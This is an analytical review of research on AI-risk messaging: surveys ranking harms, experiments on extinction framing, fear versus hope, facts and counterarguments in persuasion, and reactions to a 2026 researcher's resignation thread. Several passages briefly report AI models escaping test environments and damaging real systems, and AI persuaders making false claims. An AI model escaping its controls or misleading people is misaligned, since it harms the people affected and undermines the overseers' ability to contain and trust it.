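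## Message tests on which harm to mention first

Advocates who have given up jargon still have to decide which danger to mention first. PauseAI and MIRI most want to prevent extinction, but lost jobs and chatbots that harm children are closer to most people's lives. Campaigners, academics and pollsters have tried to find out which opening works best, but they have measured quite different things.

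### Eighteen messages in order of preference

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans. All three organisations want the public more involved in AI policy, and the survey was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

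Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Because people have to choose, they can't rate every message highly.

The 1,063 people saw four messages in each of 15 questions, which makes 63,780 showings. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3,540 showings each. The simplest way to score a message is:

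score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people chose a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. A message that people chose equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

Messaging about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also scored well, with little difference between them. Messaging about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

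In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract nevertheless calls it the lowest theme "across all demographics", and others have repeated that claim.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible harms work better than abstract ones, and that the theme matters more than the wording. Their results partly contradict both conclusions. Few Americans have any experience of weapons of mass destruction, yet that theme scored higher than mental health and inequality, which many of them know at first hand. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Since one sentence can change a theme's average that much, the three sentences about extinction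 are limited evidence for judging that theme.

### Preference, persuasion and action

Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so the messages' scores average zero. Some message has to come last even if people find all 18 persuasive, so last place doesn't rule out widespread worry about the harm that message describes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar figure.

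The ranking is better evidence of salience, since people had to choose between worries, and that makes it useful to campaigners. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk*, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, and that the remaining problem is that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

But the survey had no control group and did not ask people for their views before and after reading, so it can't show that any message changed anyone's mind or would lead anyone to act. Respondents were guessing what would move them. In the accompanying focus groups, participants who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that came first in the survey, may therefore be a poor choice for getting people to protest or write to legislators.

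An experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy gives more reason to doubt it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed people competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted policy views in the expected directions but made people less likely to engage with petitions on Change.org. Attitudes were also a poor guide to action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). AI models talked to people about eight British petitions, and their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on signing.

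Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything. The group then ran a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, to test how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index, at 100, while job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. Job losses did not come first, but extinction again did badly, this time in a different country and with a different method.

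The organisations behind the American survey had an interest in its result. Trippenbach and colleagues begin their paper by arguing that extinction messages fail, then present the survey as validation, and they chose the wording of the messages themselves. But they take extinction risk seriously, and hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to laws that reduce it too. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the summary on the Centre for Future Generations' website, says that this strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The survey didn't test this claim, and Trippenbach and colleagues call their theory "contingent" in the paper's limitations section.

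### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics, such as Dylan Baker of DAIR, would object to opening with extinction even if it drew large crowds, because they think it distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether opening with extinction distracts the public in this way.

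They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential threats, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

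The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on each measure of that concern. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

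| Question about present harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big would the impact be? (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
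| How big would the impact be? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that someone who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. It is weaker evidence against Baker's complaint about regulators, because a legislature has limited time, while a survey respondent can rate both harms as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to treat AI as human, makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

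*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to write laws about future AI. It finds the argument "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction. This weakens the argument but doesn't rule it out, since attention to present harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

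### Fear and hope in the same warning

A speaker who does open with extinction has to choose a tone. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, her master's research at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used it or it got out of control. One focused only on the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

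The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the risk "extremely high", against 2 per cent in the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The article also raised support for a six-month pause the most.

All three articles, however, increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it most on average, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. People who read the hopeful article found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Roniger concludes that advocates of regulation should both frighten people and explain why regulation would be effective.

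Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and by her own account she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than the emotion may explain part of the difference. (She did ask participants what they had felt, which helps a little.)

Roniger's participants still took the danger more seriously after reading the frightening article, as did Hoes and Gilardi's after the extinction headlines. This is a problem for one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting the message, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches attention and is then dismissed. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this defence in the case of AI. Extinction may instead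 rank low because people have more pressing things to worry about, which was also the most common reason for rejecting the 22-word statement in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), it expected that a speaker would do best to mention present problems first, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk, and finally call for regulation.

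In the first round, in July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of a recent incident in which an AI system had escaped a test environment and done real damage. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger of catastrophe had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in July, but now seemed plausible to them.

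Engagious does not explain why the executives failed with conservatives. One possible reason is that listeners wonder what a company gains by calling its own product dangerous, as many critics of the 2023 statement did. If so, PauseAI's advice to cite the companies' own predictions may work better with some audiences than with others. The type of messenger doesn't always matter. Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and his colleagues found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered messages about AI and the environment, though neither has a product to sell.

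Focus groups can show how people reason and which phrases annoy them, but not how many people in a country would react the same way. The firm didn't assign participants to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds. It dropped the complaint that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001* and *Terminator*. Any of these changes may have helped. The incident is the most likely cause, because it answered the doubt people had raised in July, but an experiment is needed to test this.

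Other researchers have experimental evidence that concrete stories work. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a tool that people use to write a scenario with an AI about how a distant risk would affect their own lives. In two experiments, the tool made such risks feel closer. The paper also warns that extra detail can make a story less credible, and that a personal story may distract from the risk's political causes.

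These results suggest that Trippenbach and colleagues didn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of concreteness. Their messages about jobs and children were both more familiar and more concrete than their messages about extinction, so it's hard to tell which quality people responded to. The paper discusses a good test case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although no such war had happened. It attributes the film's success to the fact that audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, a real incident could give people the reference point that extinction lacked at the time of the October 2025 survey.

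### The case for opening with jobs, and its price

Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then discussing the incident, then catastrophe, and finally specific laws. A speaker can follow this order without hiding or understating the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues would go further and build the campaign itself around everyday harms. They expect the same laws to address both everyday harms and catastrophic ones. For instance, outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability, which would also apply to far more dangerous systems.

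In the 2023 dialogue about protests, Rob Miles worried that familiar complaints give opponents something easier to refute than the distinctive claim about AGI. None of these studies tested that worry. Engagious played participants an optimistic script from the other side, and they found its promises about health, food and the economy hard to believe. But the script made a case for AI without rebutting the advocates' arguments. A cleverer opponent would say that new technology has always created new jobs, and leave listeners to assume that the fear of extinction is just as mistaken. To test whether this works, researchers could give one group only the extinction argument and another the same argument after one about jobs, have an opponent rebut the jobs argument, and compare how many in each group still believed the extinction argument.

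Until someone does that, Miles's objection is a reasonable guess about how debates go, whereas evidence from two countries suggests that extinction is a weak way to get attention. A campaigner therefore has good grounds to begin with something familiar. The larger risk is that opponents grant the familiar complaint, which would satisfy many of the campaign's supporters without anyone having refuted its case. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that governments might respond with parental controls for chatbots or content warnings, which would "pacify public concern" without giving anyone the power to deal with a dangerous system.

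How much the choice of harm matters depends on what advocates are asking for. Engagious tested six measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to the general idea of "more regulation". Advocates who want only these measures can probably win support for them without mentioning extinction.

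Some conservative men in the groups feared that China would carry on if the United States restrained itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which PauseAI asks for. But a pause is harder to justify with worries about jobs or children. Retraining or unemployment pay might satisfy someone who is worried about work, and an age limit might satisfy a parent. Neither worry is a reason for a company to stop training a model that it hasn't released to anyone. A campaigner who wants superintelligence stopped can open with jobs, but has to raise the risk of extinction while people are still listening.

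## Experiments on facts, counterarguments and caveats

An advocate who has people's attention has to decide how much of the argument to give them. Extra facts might convince people or bore them. Mentioning an objection might seem fair or raise a doubt, and admitting uncertainty might win trust or lose it. A few researchers have run tests of AI risk arguments that bear on these choices, and many more have tested the same choices on other subjects.

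### Arguments for AI risk, with and without objections

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young (2024) describe four polls of about 570 Americans in total, which they ran for the research group AI Impacts. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". The person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again.

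In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many people lowered theirs while saying they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent gave the same answer twice.

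They think the counterarguments caused the difference. That is plausible, but they compared successive polls and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. The numbers are also small. In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 polls. In the main poll, about 100 people went up and 75 went down, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 15 polls. So there is better evidence that estimates fell in the first poll than that they rose in the main one.

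Grace and Young report that the average estimate in the main poll rose by "about 1.3%", without saying whether they mean percentage points. They probably do, which would take the average from 24 per cent to 25.3 per cent. A relative rise would take it only to 24.3 per cent, so the change is tiny either way.

The results also depended on whether people answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young suspects that buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

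The buttons also distort the size of a change. One covered 5 to 25 per cent, so someone could go from 6 to 24 per cent without pressing a different button. To calculate averages, Grace and Young replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, which is about 2 per cent for 1 to 5 and about 11 per cent for 5 to 25. Someone whose real estimate rose from 4 to 6 per cent would therefore be counted as going from about 2 to about 11.

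One of the eleven arguments was a control, which presented AI's growing role in making music as a threat to humanity. It ranked third for being compelling but third from last at raising estimates. A LessWrong reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it is quite a good argument, but not for extinction. The result is still a reason to be wary of surveys in which people pick the most compelling message, like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues.

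The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners cite experts constantly. A likely reason, which readers spotted, is that the text gave 5 per cent as an example of the risk that experts see, and many participants had started well above that. Such a figure can reassure people who had guessed higher, even if it alarms those who have never considered the danger.

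Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people in the United States read one of four short texts about AI risk and then asked how the text had changed their level of concern. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, which asked people for the same estimate twice, most didn't change their answer. Wilson's different question may explain his much larger effect, because people may well say they are more concerned out of politeness, especially the 20 participants who were his friends and relatives. He found no statistically significant difference between the four texts, which ranged from a summary of expert opinion to a story about gradually losing control.

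### A public event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data.

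Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They could match both sets of answers for 89 people, who had chosen one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The last column of the table gives the average change in percentage points, calculated from the midpoint of each range.

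| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

Newcomers moved most. Only two experts moved, both down, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better equipped to engage with the objections. A simpler explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. Three-quarters of the people who knew "a great deal" didn't move either.

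The audience was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction, against 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments, the speaker, or a feeling that one ought to agree with him. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only afterwards, when people who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew before. That would put the people who changed most in the newcomers' row. Kestin and Soares also did not check whether anyone still held the new view a month later. Soares had a stake in the result, as the speaker and as an author of both the book and the study.

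Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people whose estimates rose tended to grow more confident, which Kestin and Soares took as a sign that people had gained clarity and updated their beliefs. That interpretation calls for caution, because in Scharrer's experiments people sometimes became more confident merely because a text was easy to read.

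### Whether more facts persuade

A talk mixes facts, stories and personality. The best evidence on how well facts alone persuade comes from experiments that used AI persuaders, because researchers can instruct an AI to argue in a particular way thousands of times.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with AI models about political issues such as healthcare and immigration. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and facts and evidence. Models that concentrated on facts shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral appeals shifted opinions less than either. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated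 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

When the models made more claims, more of them were also false. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

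In a later study by the same group, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models were more persuasive than ordinary volunteers, professional canvassers and champion debaters in typed conversations about British policy. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's typing speed and message length, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters.

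Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 added about as much persuasion as going from 10 to 20. It also held among the human groups alone. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

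This is strong evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence of its cause. Slowing the AI down changed the length and pace of its messages as well as the number of claims. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which may have been due to chance. Most of the persuasion had also worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was too small to detect.

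Unlike a leaflet, a conversation also lets the persuader choose facts to suit what the other person has just said. In the 2025 study, talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. The findings therefore apply better to ControlAI's meetings with legislators than to a placard or an open letter.

Research on fixed messages is older and broader. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) combines 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer might face. It expresses each choice's advantage as a correlation. If half the people in a study get each version and half of everyone is persuaded, a correlation of 0.10 means the better version persuaded 55 per cent of its readers and the other 45 per cent. The last column shows where the result of a new study would probably fall.

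| Choice | Studies | Average advantage | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence rather than less | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Vivid rather than plain wording | 37 | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Spelling out the argument | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 |
| Stating the conclusion | 17 | 0.102 | −0.185 to 0.373 |
| A specific rather than a general recommendation | 18 | 0.101 | −0.158 to 0.347 |
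| Naming sources | 13 | 0.072 | −0.112 to 0.251 |
| Mentioning the other side | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |

O'Keefe and Hoeken expect only two of the 30 choices to help nearly every time, and adding evidence is one of them. With the others, a writer who follows the average will sometimes pick the worse version. The result for specific recommendations bears on the slogan "Pause AI", whose lack of detail Holly Elmore defended. On average, messages that leave out the details persuade slightly fewer readers. But the results vary too widely to show whether any one slogan would do better with details, and many of these studies were about topics like dental care. Small differences between versions also don't mean that messages fail, since both versions may work well.

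Facts are less useful for getting people to act than for changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures on a petition. Information still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Facts about the problem are therefore more useful to a campaigner addressing sceptics than to one addressing supporters.

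Facts about what an action would achieve may work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI tell people what a donation to Save the Children would accomplish, then gave them a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

### What the three-country experiment tested

None of this shows that facts about AI change people's views on AI policy. In their experiment on political narratives in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston and colleagues did not vary the facts that people received. They measured what people knew beforehand and found that most knew little. Only 24 per cent knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and about 12 per cent could say roughly how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers.

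The researchers then showed people one of three statements by a fictional politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined both. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement contained a forecast and a promise, so either may have caused the change. People who knew less about AI did not respond differently from those who knew more.

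About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy views. They note that effects of this kind, which come from putting an idea in someone's mind, tend to fade faster than effects of new information. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what an explanatory campaign would do.

The drop in willingness to sign petitions came from the optimistic and balanced statements, which each lowered it by about 3 percentage points. The pessimistic statement, which was closest to what campaigners for a pause would say, had no significant effect. Intentions were also a poor guide to action, since almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3 per cent did.

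### Raising the other side's objections

On average, stating objections makes writers more persuasive if they rebut them and less persuasive if they don't. The average in the bottom row of O'Keefe and Hoeken's results hides these opposite effects, so it suggests that mentioning the other side makes no difference. Daniel O'Keefe had already separated them in an earlier analysis, which he summarised in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Compared with ignoring objections, rebutting them had a correlation of 0.08 with persuasion across 42 studies, or 54 per cent against 46 in the terms used above. Stating them without an answer had a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies, or 47.5 per cent against 52.5. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports the same order, with rebutted objections most persuasive and unanswered ones least, in an experiment with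 17 different messages.

The tests on AI risk fit this. Estimates fell when Grace and Young listed counterarguments without answering them, and rose at Harvard, where Soares replied to Kestin's objections. The two tests differed in so many other ways that the fit is only suggestive. A reader of the AI Impacts report proposed printing a response under each counterargument to see whether estimates still fall.

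Battiston's balanced statement is a partial exception, since it mentioned AI's benefits without rebutting them but had more than half the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention. However, it also promised protection for workers, which may explain much of that effect.

An advocate with room to answer an objection should therefore usually raise it, as PauseAI does with Yann LeCun's dissent in its flyer. An advocate with room only to mention the objection must choose between persuasion and candour. The loss of persuasion is small (a correlation of −0.05), and someone who thinks the objection is serious has reasons to state it that persuasion studies don't measure.

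### Whether caveats cost trust

Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues studied how people react when a source admits doubt, rather than reporting somebody else's objection. In five experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the numbers and the source only slightly. Most of that loss came from caveats in words rather than in numbers.

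This suggests that an advocate who gives a range for the risk will lose less trust than one who adds that nobody can be sure. But an unemployment figure comes from a count with a known margin of error, whereas a probability of extinction is a judgement. Readers may trust a range of 10 to 25 per cent more than they should because it looks like a measurement.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked at hedging in their 2026 conversations. The AI models hedged less than the human persuaders, but they also used fewer words that express strong conviction. Adjusting for both did not reduce the AI's advantage, so confident wording does not explain why the models were more persuasive. However, the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to hedge more or less, which a test of caveats would require.

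Campaigners have mostly argued about other kinds of caveat, such as the condition missing from the title of MIRI's book, the limit missing from "Pause AI", and Rob Miles's doubt about whether his own demand would help. Neither van der Bles and her colleagues nor anyone else cited here tested these caveats. García Martínez's advice to be open about uncertainty with parliamentarians is based on experience.

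### What is known about specialists

Nearly everyone who took part in this research was a member of the public, and many were paid volunteers from online panels. The expert persuaders in the 2026 study were also debating ordinary volunteers. The only results for people with specialist knowledge of AI risk come from the ten self-described experts at Harvard, and there are no results for legislators or their advisers.

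O'Keefe's summary offers an indirect clue. Many experiments have found that people who think harder about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments, so good arguments gain and bad ones lose. People think harder when a subject affects them or when they know something about it, and specialists in AI do both. (O'Keefe warns that defining a good argument is itself complicated.)

In the 2026 conversations, ordinary listeners were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A campaigner who makes many unchecked claims can expect a general audience to miss the errors, at least until someone better informed joins the conversation. An AI researcher advising a minister is likely to catch some of the errors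 and, if O'Keefe's clue is right, will then find the rest of the argument less convincing. Nobody has tested this by giving researchers or ministers' advisers a careful and a careless version of the same case.

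## The resignation thread and advertising campaigns of late 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and explained why in a thread on the social network X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

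More senior people had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer readers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared their posts.

| Who left, and when | What the person warned of | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
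| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within days |

Two days after the thread appeared, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put its view count above 150 million. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but one account can view a post many times, and a view doesn't show that anyone read past the first line.

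### Why this thread spread

One explanation is the wording. Readers of Coxon's main sentence learned who was worried, what might happen and how soon, without needing to know anything about AI companies. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the line he quotes is a complaint about one company's priorities. Sharma's resignation letter was two pages long with footnotes, according to Tech Brew (2026), and in it he worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI. But Sharma also supplied a short, alarming line, which didn't spread nearly as far, and Coxon's own post was lengthy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

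Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that Coxon also gave up money, leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the suspicion many critics had voiced about the 2023 extinction statement, that such warnings advertise the product, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. The thread already had 115 million views when Axios published this, so giving up the shares probably helped his credibility more than his initial reach.

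His former colleagues quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to worry more. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Hubinger's reply with making Congress pay attention, since lawmakers could hardly dismiss him as an activist.

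Lichtenberg's favourite explanation is timing. Three organisations that track opinion found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. This opposition may have made people readier to hear bad news about AI, although worrying about electricity prices gives them no particular reason to expect extinction.

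The summer's incidents more closely match what Coxon was warning about. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Forlini thinks one of these break-ins, at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the public a tangible example of AI going wrong. Engagious's August focus groups had reacted to a real incident in much the same way.

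Chance may have mattered as much as any of this. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post in the first hour, can start the process. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. Coxon's thread differed from the earlier posts in wording, timing and support, so the effect of any one of these can't be isolated. Advocates who reuse his sentence shouldn't expect to reach as many people as he did.

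### What the summaries left out

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* sets out an argument that is more specific than the lines everyone quoted. Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Researchers at these companies can see the hazards clearly.
2. They carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.
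3. Safety work done under that pressure is not good enough.
4. Private companies should therefore not decide alone whether to build such systems.

He also compared his two employers, writing that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". If racing is irresponsible in itself, this is consistent with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. But many people who read only the thread probably assumed he had witnessed wrongdoing.

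His optimism was also left out. According to the technology site CTech, he thought companies and governments could coordinate to slow the race, and that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies more viable. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, people who read about promising remedies were more confident that regulation would work, so the omission may have weakened the message.

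Hubinger's number is a personal estimate covering ten years, while Coxon was describing what AI researchers thought could happen by about 2030. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question specified losing control of AI.

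### How sceptics answered

Several technology journalists objected that the thread contained nothing anyone could check. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs.

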